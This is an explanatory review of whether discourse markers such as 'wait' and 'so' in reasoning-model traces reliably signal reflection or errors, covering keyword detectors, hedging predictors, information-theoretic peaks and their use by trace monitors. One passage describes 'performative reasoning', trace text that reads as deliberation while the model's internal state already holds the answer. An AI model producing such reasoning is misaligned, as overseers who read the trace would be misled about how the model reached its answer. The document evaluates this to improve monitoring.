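# Discourse Markers as Signs of Reasoning in Language Model Outputs

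## What discourse markers are and what they are supposed to show

Discourse markers are words and short phrases, such as "so", "but", "wait" and "therefore", that signal how one stretch of text relates to the next. They are very common in the working notes that some AI language models write before they answer a question. Many researchers, and some of the tools that process these notes, treat the words as signs of where a model is reasoning. An invented example will help in discussing whether this is justified. A school buys 17 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 30 pencils. How many remain?

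1. I need the total number of pencils, minus the 30 the school gives away.
2. I'll split 17 boxes into 10 and 7.
3. 10 times 12 is 120, and 7 times 12 is 74.
4. So the school starts with 194 pencils.
5. Wait, 7 times 12 is 84, not 74.
6. So the school starts with 204 pencils.
7. 204 minus 30 is 174.
8. Therefore the answer is 174.

### How a model produces such a text

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. A short word like "So" is usually one token, while "Alternatively" may take two or three. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability that token v comes next is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u. The model then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After sentence 4, for instance, it might give "Wait"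 a probability of 0.3 and "Now" a probability of 0.5, so which word appears depends partly on chance.

The scores come from hidden activations, long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes at each token. These activations don't appear in the text, but a researcher with a copy of the model can record them.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before giving its final answer. This written work is called a reasoning trace, or trace. To study a trace, researchers divide it into steps, which are sentences in some studies and paragraphs in others.

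Sentence 5 is a reflection, meaning a step that checks, doubts or revises earlier steps. It is a corrective reflection, because the model was heading for 164 before it and gets 174 after it. If the trace had continued with "Wait, let me check: 174 plus 30 is 204, good," that would have been a confirmatory reflection, after which the model keeps the same answer. Both reflections open with "Wait", but the word isn't necessary to either. Without it, sentence 5 would still correct the 74.

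### What the words do in human language

Linguists studied these words long before language models existed, and Deborah Schiffrin's 1987 book *Discourse Markers* made the term popular. On the usual account, markers manage the flow of a conversation or text. They are only loosely tied to the grammar of their sentence and usually don't affect whether it is true (sentence 4 is false with or without "So"). Linguists now assign functions to markers, many of which grammarians once dismissed as fillers. Some of these functions concern the speaker's own thinking. For example, "oh" can signal a realisation and "I mean" a rephrasing. "Wait" looks like a marker of this kind, which is presumably why readers are so tempted to treat it as a glimpse of the machine's thinking when it appears in a machine's text.

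A widely held view in linguistics is that the parts of a coherent text are related whether or not a word marks the relation, so markers are an incomplete guide to these relations. For example, sentence 7 follows from sentence 6 without a marker.

Two groups of markers matter most for reasoning traces. Hesitation markers, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", signal doubt or a change of course. Inference markers, such as "so", "thus" and "therefore", signal a conclusion or a next step. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" is the most common reflection word in the DeepSeek-R1 family of models.

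Researchers define discourse markers differently, and some definitions assume what the markers are supposed to show. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, define "discourse tokens" as words "marking pivotal steps in problem solving". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use a list that ranges from "hmm" and "oops" to "I", "we" and "using". Defining markers by their linguistic function leaves open whether they accompany pivotal steps.

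### The "aha moment"

The current interest in these words goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The score depended on a correct final answer and on putting the working between the right tags, not on wording. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's working grew much longer.

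Partway through training, a DeepSeek model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started over. DeepSeek took this passage, together with a sudden rise in the word "wait", as evidence that the model had taught itself to rethink. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise explains the "aha moment" as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text, often signaled by "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek later cut back on anthropomorphic description after comments from peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

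Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "check", and the frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and response length jumped. If the curve for "wait" shows raw counts rather than occurrences per thousand tokens, longer responses may explain some of the spike.

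*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) made a larger correction. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. But 13 of 14 such models began using it when their developers trained them on written reasoning traces. None of the 18 runs was R1-Zero, so DeepSeek's observation may still be right about that model. Evidently, though, a model can get much better at mathematics while almost never writing "wait". Where the word is common, it has usually come from the training data, and reinforcement learning has sometimes then made it more frequent.

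DeepSeek wanted the released R1 model's reasoning traces to engage users, so human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's output in a conversational, first-person style, and a language model used those examples to rewrite more. DeepSeek warns that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". It then used about 800,000 samples to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which picked up the style as well as the mathematical ability. Much of the research on discourse markers uses R1 or one of these smaller models, and therefore studies a single company's style.

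### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that "wait" matters in a trace may mean that markers show where reasoning happens, that markers cause better reasoning, or that watching for markers is a useful way to monitor a model. A single paper can move from one of these claims to another. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) first report that information about the correct answer peaks at words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which is a claim about where reasoning happens. They then find that blocking these words lowers accuracy more than blocking the same number of random tokens, and conclude that the words are crucial, which is a claim about cause.

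Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known support for the causal claim in *s1*. Whenever their model began to end its reasoning, they appended "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. However, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending the word sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and mostly leaves the answer unchanged. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing models from writing such words shortens their traces while keeping performance acceptable.

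In practice, discourse markers are supposed to help with monitoring. A monitor is a program or second model that reads a trace to detect errors, misconduct or a settled answer. For safety, a "wait" would ideally show where the model doubted itself or changed its plan. For efficiency, it would ideally separate the useful part of a trace from unnecessary double-checking, so that the model can stop early. Kou and colleagues note that some existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty already treat these words as signs of doubt.

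None of these claims implies the others. Brake lights show where a driver is slowing down, but cutting the wire to the lights does not stop the brakes from working. Markers could likewise be accurate signs with no causal role. They could also have an effect without being accurate signs. Appending "Wait" might help only because the model then generates more tokens, even if the markers it writes unprompted don't coincide with important steps in its reasoning. For monitoring, markers don't have to cause anything, but they must be reliable signs in the particular model being monitored.

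### Four meanings of "where reasoning happens"

The claim about where is itself vague. Researchers have measured at least four different things under that heading.

Researchers use information measures to find where information about the answer appears in a trace. Qian and colleagues recorded the hidden activations at each token and estimated their mutual information with the activations for the correct answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimate is low and steady for most of a trace, with sudden jumps at a few tokens. A jump at the start of sentence 5 in the pencil problem would mean that the activations there contain more information about the correct answer than those nearby, but it would not show whether the model goes on to use that information.

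Another meaning is a place where the model is undecided, which can be measured by token entropy, or how spread out the next-token probabilities are. If two words are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 1 bit; if one word has a probability of 0.99 and another has the rest, it is about 0.08 bits. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens from one model's traces. Over half the tokens had almost no entropy, while "wait", "however" and "thus" were among those with the most. This fits the idea that such words appear where the reasoning could go in different directions. But entropy is also high when the model is about equally likely to write "So" or "Thus", even though that choice doesn't affect its reasoning about the pencils.

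A researcher may instead want to know which step changes the answer, which attribution studies test by rewriting the trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) has the model replace a sentence with one that has a different meaning, lets it finish from there, and repeats the process up to 100 times. The more the distribution of final answers changes, the higher the original sentence's counterfactual importance. In the pencil trace, one could replace sentence 5 with, for example, "Now I subtract the 30." If most of the new endings give 164, the correction mattered. If the model usually corrects the error a few lines later anyway, sentence 5 wasn't needed.

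A test that takes less compute cuts the trace off after each step and makes the model answer immediately. This test can rank the steps differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculation steps changed these forced answers the most, while sentences that plan or express uncertainty had more counterfactual importance. Both methods measure the effect of a whole sentence, so neither isolates the effect of a "Wait" at the start of it.

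The last possible meaning of a marker is that the model's internal state changes there. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) train probes, small classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its activations, and track the predictions through the trace. Suppose the pencil problem were multiple choice. If a probe predicted 164 through sentence 4 and switched to 174 at sentence 5, "Wait" would accompany a real change. If it confidently predicted 174 from sentence 1, the stumble and recovery would be performative reasoning, text that reads as deliberation although the internal state already holds the answer. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) identified features in the activations just before "wait" that raise or lower its probability, and found that many of them influence what comes next, such as a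 fresh start or a double-check.

These measurements may disagree, even on eight sentences. The probe's reading could shift at the end of sentence 4, before any marker. Entropy could peak at the choice of "Wait", and information about the answer could jump at "204". The step with the most counterfactual importance could be the plan in sentence 2, which has no marker.

### Precision and recall

Whichever meaning one chooses, a marker can appear without the reasoning it is supposed to show, or be missing when that reasoning occurs. The first error lowers precision, which is the share of marked steps that contain the reasoning, and the second lowers recall, which is the share of steps containing the reasoning that are marked.

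A crude detector might flag every sentence that opens with "So" or "Therefore" as a step that works out a new result. In the pencil trace, it would flag sentences 4, 6 and 8. Sentence 8 only repeats a number, so its precision is two out of three. New results appear in sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so its recall is two out of five.

Kou and colleagues measured how well "wait" signals an error. They gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences. In a version of OLMo-3, an openly released model, after reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the flawed solutions (the recall) and 25.4% of the correct ones.

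Precision depends on how common errors are. If half of all solutions contain an error, about 74% of the flagged solutions are flawed. If one in ten does, then among 1,000 solutions the word flags about 74 of the 100 flawed ones and 229 of the 900 sound ones, and precision drops to 24%. Before reinforcement learning, the word flagged 47.1% of flawed solutions and 19.9% of sound ones, so anyone who wants these numbers for another model, or a later version of the same one, has to run the test again.

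## How well word lists find reflection and predict errors

The simplest way to find reflection in a trace is to search for words from a list. The search takes almost no compute and needs only the text. But its precision and recall depend on the list, and researchers make these lists in quite different ways.

### How researchers make the lists

Many lists are hand-picked. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for example, counts a response as reflective if it contains at least one expression such as "wait", "hold on", "let me check", "rethink" or "verify".

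Researchers can also build a list from the traces themselves. One method is to split the traces into paragraphs and keep the words that most often open one. This can find words that researchers would not have thought of, but many paragraphs open with words like "so" or "now" that only introduce the next calculation, so someone still has to prune the list. Another method is to keep the words that are more common in reflective responses than in others. This requires knowing beforehand which responses are reflective, and any mistakes in sorting them carry over into the list. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses a related method, in which a language model picks out reflection words from the output of two small DeepSeek models and word statistics help decide which words to keep.

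In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) make separate lists for each model. They start with two groups of words that several language models agree on, one for doubting and one for checking. They then collect phrases of one to three words that appear in at least 9 of 90 traces from the model. They add a phrase to the doubting or checking list if its embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, is clearly closer to that group of starting words than to the other.

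Hand-picked lists can differ considerably in the terms they include. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 terms and *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses 17, but only nine terms appear in both lists.

| On both lists | Only in Liu and colleagues | Only in *From Emergence to Control* |
|---|---|---|
| recheck, rethink, reconsider, reevaluate, re-evaluate, reexamine, re-examine, check again, think again | reassess, reevaluation, reanalyze, double-check, verify again, go over the steps | wait, try again, re-check, re-think, re-consider, consider again, evaluate again, examine again |

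Some differences between the word lists are only hyphens. The most important difference is "wait", which Liu and colleagues deliberately left out, along with "try again", because both often produced false positives. In *From Emergence to Control*, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflections detected in one DeepSeek model's output. If that figure counts individual occurrences, dropping "wait" from the list would remove all but about 3% of the detections.

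Models also use different reflection words. Liu and colleagues found "re-examine" and "verify again" in Qwen2.5 models but not in DeepSeek's, while Llama models often wrote "think again". Kou and colleagues note that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and hardly ever writes "wait". *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* argues that a fixed list is good enough because its words overlap strongly with the most frequent reflection words of three other models. But the overlap includes "but" and "check", which are also common in text without any reflection.

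A word's position can help separate its uses. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts a marker only if it appears among the first three words of a sentence. This rule would accept the "Wait" in sentence 5 of the pencil problem and reject the "wait" in "the customers wait 12 minutes" if other words come before that clause in the sentence.

### Comparing keywords with a language model's labels

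To measure how often a word list misclassifies passages, researchers need a separate judgment of which passages are reflective. They usually have another language model make that judgment, because reading thousands of traces themselves would be slow.

Liu and colleagues applied their list to 40,000 responses per model (500 mathematics questions, with eight responses at each of ten randomness settings). Even this cautious list produced false positives. One response, to a question about multiples of 23, contained a plan to try a value of k and, if it failed, to "increase k and check again", which describes a search procedure rather than a reconsideration.

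Keyword searches also miss reflection phrased in other words, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the responses as well. It also made mistakes. When another question asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, the response tried 496, noted that it isn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this as reflection, although the response was only working through candidates.

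The researchers then combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's errors. If the combination keeps only what both methods flag, it discards every reflection without a keyword, and finding those was a main reason for using GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was also not an independent check, because its instructions gave the same 15 keywords as examples of reflection.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ties the labels to wording even more closely. Under its instructions for the labelling model, a reflection should contain explicit self-referential language, such as "Let me reconsider". "7 times 12 is 84, not 74" might therefore not count as a reflection, even though it corrects the error in the pencil problem.

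Labelling models can also get a trend backwards. Kou and colleagues compared two of them with a panel of human experts on a small sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken before and after reinforcement learning. The experts' labels showed the share of sentences that revised earlier work rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One model's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

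*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It tests the keywords "wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively" on 1,000 traces in which a small DeepSeek model solved grade-school mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acted as the judge and labelled 28,413 steps, each a paragraph long.

The keywords and the judge agreed on 87.3% of the steps, but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 82.7%, because the judge found a reflection in only 17.3% of them. Treating the judge's labels as correct gives the keywords a precision of 64.8% and a recall of 59.0%. Their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high, was 61.7%.

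The judge and the keyword search disagreed partly because the judge marked only the step where a reflection begins, while the search flagged every step with a keyword. A second "wait" in the same reflection therefore counted as a false positive, so precision for reflection in general is probably higher than 64.8%. The misses are a bigger problem. A longer list would catch the ones that contained phrases like "Hold on, is that right?", but no list would catch the steps that re-checked earlier work without any telltale phrase.

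The keywords flagged 15.8% of steps overall, close to the judge's 17.3%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A list can evidently give a decent estimate of how much a model reflects even when it is a poor guide to where. Mislabelled steps also matter less when a researcher averages over thousands of them, as Yan and colleagues did to find a way of steering reflection, but a monitor that reads a single trace can't do this.

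False alarms also add up over a trace. The keywords flagged 6.7% of the steps the judge labeled non-reflective, and an average trace had about 23 such steps. If the false alarms were spread at random, about 80% of traces would contain at least one. If one keyword is enough to classify a whole response as reflective, almost every long response will therefore be classified that way.

### Why a keyword detector cannot validate itself

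*From Emergence to Control* presents its 97.2% figure as part of a validation. The researchers searched a model's answers to 500 mathematics problems for their 17 terms, found that "wait" dominated the results, and concluded that the word reliably indicates reflection.

The paper defines a reflection as a response that contains one of the 17 terms, so by definition its search can't produce a false positive or miss a reflection. The 97.2% shows which listed word is most common among the hits, but not how many hits are real reflections or how many reflections contain no listed word.

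Suppose a set of traces contains 100 reflections and the search finds 59 of them, matching the recall in *ReflCtrl*. If "wait" appears in 97.2% of those 59, it accompanies about 57 of the 100 reflections and misses the other 43. It may still be the best single word to search for. Validation requires labels made without the list, such as labels from human readers.

### Reflection words in base models

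The choice of list also affects whether models are found to reflect before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and found self-reflection in nearly all of them. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In the middle of a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This looks like reflection to a human reader, but it contains none of the 15 terms on the researchers' list, because they had excluded the two phrases that signal it.

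This result is compatible with the finding by Kou and colleagues that Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait", because those models write "recheck" and "double-check" instead.

Counts after training are just as hard to interpret, because fewer reflection words can mean that a model checks its work less or that it has fewer mistakes to fix. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) searched 256 responses to each of 500 questions and found that two Qwen2.5 models used substantially fewer reflection phrases after reinforcement learning, whereas R1-Zero had used more. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, additional training also made reflection keywords rarer. In one of its examples, the original model chose the wrong sign for a quantity and then corrected itself, while the trained model set the problem up properly from the start.

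### Hedging words as predictors of wrong answers

A word that doesn't identify a reflection might still predict a wrong answer. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, tested this on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 4,428 competition-style problems from Omni-MATH, which the models answered correctly about 70% of the time, and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they answered correctly about 9% of the time.

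Trace length predicted errors only on Omni-MATH, where accuracy fell by 6.2% for R1 and 3% for Claude with each additional 1,000 words. The researchers also had another model, o3-mini, rate the most positive and most negative emotion in each trace and note which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone stayed steady or improved slightly. On the harder exam, neither length nor tone predicted accuracy.

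The measure of hedging was the share of sentences containing a word or phrase such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". More hedging was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH the correlations were −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the exam they were −0.10 and −0.04, and the last could easily be chance. Even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. The word list may partly explain the weak correlations, since it includes words like "should", "essentially" and "rather" that often express no doubt.

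Individual words predicted errors better. The researchers took every word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model and benchmark, and compared the accuracy of those traces with the average. When R1 wrote "guess" on Omni-MATH, it was right only 42% as often as usual, or about 30% of the time. "Stuck" and "hard" also went with lower accuracy. "Wait" isn't among the 25 words most consistently linked to errors. Of the inference markers, "so" went with slightly higher accuracy everywhere, but the researchers attribute this to chance. "Therefore" also went with higher accuracy, which they attribute to its frequency in mathematics, where the models did better than average.

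The 25 words also include "four", "per", "positions" and "combination", which are unrelated to doubt. "Positions" and "combination" probably come from counting problems, and discrete mathematics was the models' worst area on Omni-MATH, with accuracy below 60%, so some of these words may simply indicate a hard type of question.

The researchers' simplest rule predicts a wrong answer if any of the five worst words appears in the trace. On a test set from Omni-MATH with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it flagged 61% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. A neural network that used all 25 words was only slightly more accurate. But the models' actual accuracy is about 70%, so wrong answers are rarer than in the test set, and more than half of the flagged answers would be correct.

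The absence of hedging may be more useful. Pandey and colleagues studied 5,455 responses from seven models and found that traces without any hedging words, about a quarter of the total, were right 96.1% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about three times in four. The result also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedging words in 53% of its traces, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in less than 1%. (Both companies provide only summaries of the traces.)

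For the remaining traces, Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedging words by one plus the number of checking words, so that doubt counts for less if the model also checks its work. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The ratio scored 0.75, about the same as the model's stated confidence, and trace length scored 0.70. Combining the ratio with stated confidence gave 0.79.

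Hedging in the final answer is a weaker signal than hedging in the trace. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Much of the predictive power in these studies could come from question difficulty, since hard questions lead to both more doubt and more errors. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge this, and Yan and colleagues found the same pattern for reflection keywords. Their model reflected in 25.8% of steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones, but among questions of similar difficulty, the amount of reflection was unrelated to accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared 100 of R1-Zero's responses to each question. For nearly half the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. A predictor that only detects hard questions can still help decide which answers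 to check, but it can't distinguish correct answers to hard questions from incorrect ones.

### Predicting errors in classroom coding

The highest scores come from a different kind of text, the short justifications that models write for labels they assign. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four language models label what teachers did in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning, and justify each label. The researchers then trained five standard classifiers to predict from the words of the justification whether the label matched the human experts' label. They used 30,300 labels and kept each transcript entirely in either the training set or the test set.

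The F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.830 to 0.854, but 0.854 is the best classifier's recall. That classifier had a precision of 0.807 and an accuracy of 81.1%. These figures imply that about 54% of the test labels were in the positive class, so assigning every label to that class would give an F1 of 0.70. The paper is inconsistent about whether the positive class is the right labels or the wrong ones, which matters for using the method to catch errors.

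Wrong justifications contained more tentative words ("might", "could") and more words about thinking ("think", "realize"). Contrast words such as "but" and "however" made no clear difference. Right justifications contained more causal words such as "because" and "therefore", at 0.18 per hundred words against 0.12. At that rate, only about one in 25 justifications of 22 words would contain a causal word, so these words can't explain much of the classifier's success. Much of it probably comes from words specific to the task, such as "verbatim", which was a good sign when the label was "restating".

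One of the paper's examples shows that word categories can mislead. The model gave an incorrect label with a justification about a student's question, in which a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But the uncertainty seems to be about the measurement in the lesson, and the same sentence contains "because", which is supposedly a sign of a correct label.

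Unlike reasoning traces, these justifications were written only to explain a label, and the models didn't necessarily use them to choose it. The method also worked less well for some models. The best classifier's F1 was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Predicting an error is easier than locating it

Each of these predictors gives one score to a whole text, so even one that predicts errors well may not help locate the faulty step. Suppose the pencil trace had started with "I guess I need the total number of pencils" and had never corrected the 74, so that it ended with 164. The five-word rule would correctly flag the trace. But "guess" is in sentence 1 and the mistake is in sentence 3, so someone who checked only sentence 1 would miss it.

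Measuring how well words locate errors requires knowing where the errors are. The studies of hedging and of classroom coding recorded only whether the final answer or label was right. Kou and colleagues came closer by planting mistakes, but the marker appears after the mistake, so a monitor would have to search backwards from it.

That experiment also suggests that longer lists may not be better. Kou and colleagues used a statistic called d′ to measure how well markers separate flawed solutions from sound ones. It is zero if a marker is equally likely after both and grows as the two rates move apart. After reinforcement learning, "wait" alone scored 1.29, while a list that also included "hmm", "actually" and other markers scored 1.09. The margins of error overlap, but "wait" alone also scored higher before the training, by 0.77 to 0.57. The test covers only arithmetic slips, so it would miss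 cases where a model misreads the question and then calculates correctly.

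## Mutual information and entropy at marker words

Researchers can start with a list of words and check whether reasoning accompanies them, or they can use information measures to find the words. In the second approach, they compute a measure at every token of a trace, pick out the tokens where it is unusually high, and look at which words appear there. The two most common measures are mutual information with the correct answer and token entropy. Discourse markers often score high on both, but what those scores show depends on what each measure quantifies.

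### Scoring each token against the correct answer

The mutual information between X and Y is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains after one learns X. If the answer to a pencil problem is equally likely to be 164 or 174, its entropy is 1 bit. A clue that reveals the answer has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an irrelevant clue has none.

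Qian and colleagues try to measure this at every token, using activations from the model's last layer. The activations at token t form a vector h_t of several thousand numbers. A second vector, h_y, contains the activations the model computes when given the correct answer as input. In the conference version of their paper, they specify that the "answer" includes the worked solution as well as the final result. A high score could therefore mean that the activations at a token resemble those for a worked solution, even if they contain nothing about the final result.

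Computing mutual information exactly is impractical for vectors this long, so they use a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It takes a sample of n pairs (x, y) and works as follows:

1. Compare every x with every other x using the formula exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. The result is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Put the results in an n-by-n table, K_X.
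2. Do the same for the y's to get K_Y.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero. In matrix notation, this means multiplying by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ on both sides.
4. Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry, add everything up and divide by (n − 1)². In matrix notation, HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H)/(n − 1)².

HSIC is high if pairs with similar x's also tend to have similar y's. Suppose there are four pairs, and x and y can each take two very different values. If each value of x always comes with its own value of y, and both combinations occur twice, HSIC is 4/9 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If all four combinations occur once, both measures are zero. HSIC ranks the two cases in the same order as mutual information, but it isn't measured in bits.

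The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. Qian and colleagues chose it by searching between 50 and 400, without explaining how they judged the values.

### Where the peaks are

A token counts as a peak if its score exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in that trace. This is a standard rule for outliers. For example, if the middle half of the scores lies between 1.0 and 1.4, a peak must exceed 2.0.

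They applied the rule to 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset and six reasoning models, five of them trained on R1's output. To find the word at a peak, they passed the activations through the model's output layer and took the most probable next token.

| Model | Tokens per trace | Peaks per trace | Share of tokens | Words common at peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 508 | 2.6 | 0.5% | So, The, Let, To, and, Since |
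| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 511 | 24.5 | 4.8% | So, Let, Hmm, The, Okay |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 510 | 18.3 | 3.6% | So, Let, Hmm, The, Okay |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 511 | 10.8 | 2.1% | So, Let, Hmm, The, Okay |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 512 | 16.6 | 3.2% | So, Let, Hmm, The, Okay |
| QwQ-32B | 490 | 5.4 | 1.1% | To, the, we, Let |

Some peaks would appear even if nothing special happened at any token. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 0.35% of them, or 1.8 in a trace of 508 tokens. The smallest model's count of 2.6 peaks is not far above that, but the 8B Llama model's 24.5 is clearly far above it.

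"Hmm" and "So" fit the idea that peaks fall on discourse markers, but "The", "the" and "we" don't. The researchers removed punctuation and single characters from the raw lists before using the words in later experiments. Many of the remaining words typically open a sentence, so their position may partly explain why these tokens are unusual.

The published counts also show how often each word appears at a peak, but not how often it appears elsewhere. If a trace contained ten instances of "So" and two were at peaks, a monitor that treated every "So" as a peak would have a precision of 20%.

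The model generates its next word from the activations at a peak, before that word becomes part of its input. When the next word is "Wait", it therefore can't be the source of any information those activations contain about the answer.

The trace lengths in the table all stop at about 512 tokens, which suggests that the researchers cut generation off there. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on competition problems, so the study seems to cover mainly the openings of traces and probably misses most of the checking that models do once they have a candidate answer.

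### Reasoning models compared with their base models

Qian and colleagues suggest that peaks come from reasoning training, because they are weaker in the models that the reasoning models were trained from. They measure a peak's strength as its distance from the trace's median score, divided by Q3 − Q1. The average strength rose from 3.36 to 4.52 in the 8B Llama model and from 2.65 to 3.08 in the 14B Qwen model, but barely changed in the 32B Qwen model, from 2.55 to 2.60. If the scores are symmetric around the median, any peak that meets the rule has a strength of at least 2.

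The average score over all tokens changed much more. It rose in all five pairs of models, and in the 32B Qwen model it more than doubled, from 1.77 to 4.04. For that model, training seems to have raised the scores of nearly all tokens and done little to make particular ones stand out.

Qian and colleagues found similar results in two other subjects. Peak strength in the 8B Llama model rose from 3.52 to 4.08 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.63 to 3.84 on medical exam questions. In the medical traces, peaks also fell on "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin".

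### Two bounds on the error rate

To connect peaks with correct answers, the paper proves two bounds on the probability p that the model's answer is wrong. Let H(y) be the entropy of the correct answer, |Y| the number of possible answers, and S the information about the answer that the model's activations provide over the whole trace. Then:

- p ≥ [H(y) − S − h(p)] / log(|Y| − 1), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)
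- p ≤ ½ [H(y) − S]

Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, so H(y) is 4 bits, and the activations provide 3 bits of information about the answer. One bit of uncertainty remains. The error rate p is at most half of that, or 0.5. It must also satisfy 3.91p + h(p) ≥ 1, so it is at least about 0.12. If one more token supplied another half a bit, the range would fall to between about 0.05 and 0.25.

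The measurements by Qian and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that peaks in mutual information may help models answer correctly by increasing the total information, S. S is the sum of I(y; h_j | h_1, ..., h_{j−1}) over all tokens j, so each term counts only information that is new given all the earlier activations. The experiment measures each token's mutual information with the answer separately, so it would count repeated information more than once.

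Suppose the activations at two tokens contain the same 3 bits about the answer. The first token adds 3 bits to S and the second adds nothing, so S is 3. Measured separately, each token has 3 bits, and the total of 6 exceeds the answer's entropy of 4 bits. In the pencil trace, the activations for "Therefore" in sentence 8 could score very high simply because sentence 7 has just produced 174, and this peak would not lower either bound.

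*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs Through Information Theory* comes closer to what the bounds require because it estimates the information gained at each reasoning step and uses those estimates to find steps that fail.

Another problem with the upper bound is that its proof assumes the model always gives the most probable answer given its activations. A real model may not use all the information in its activations, so it could write 164 when an ideal observer of the same activations would choose 174. The lower bound doesn't need this assumption.

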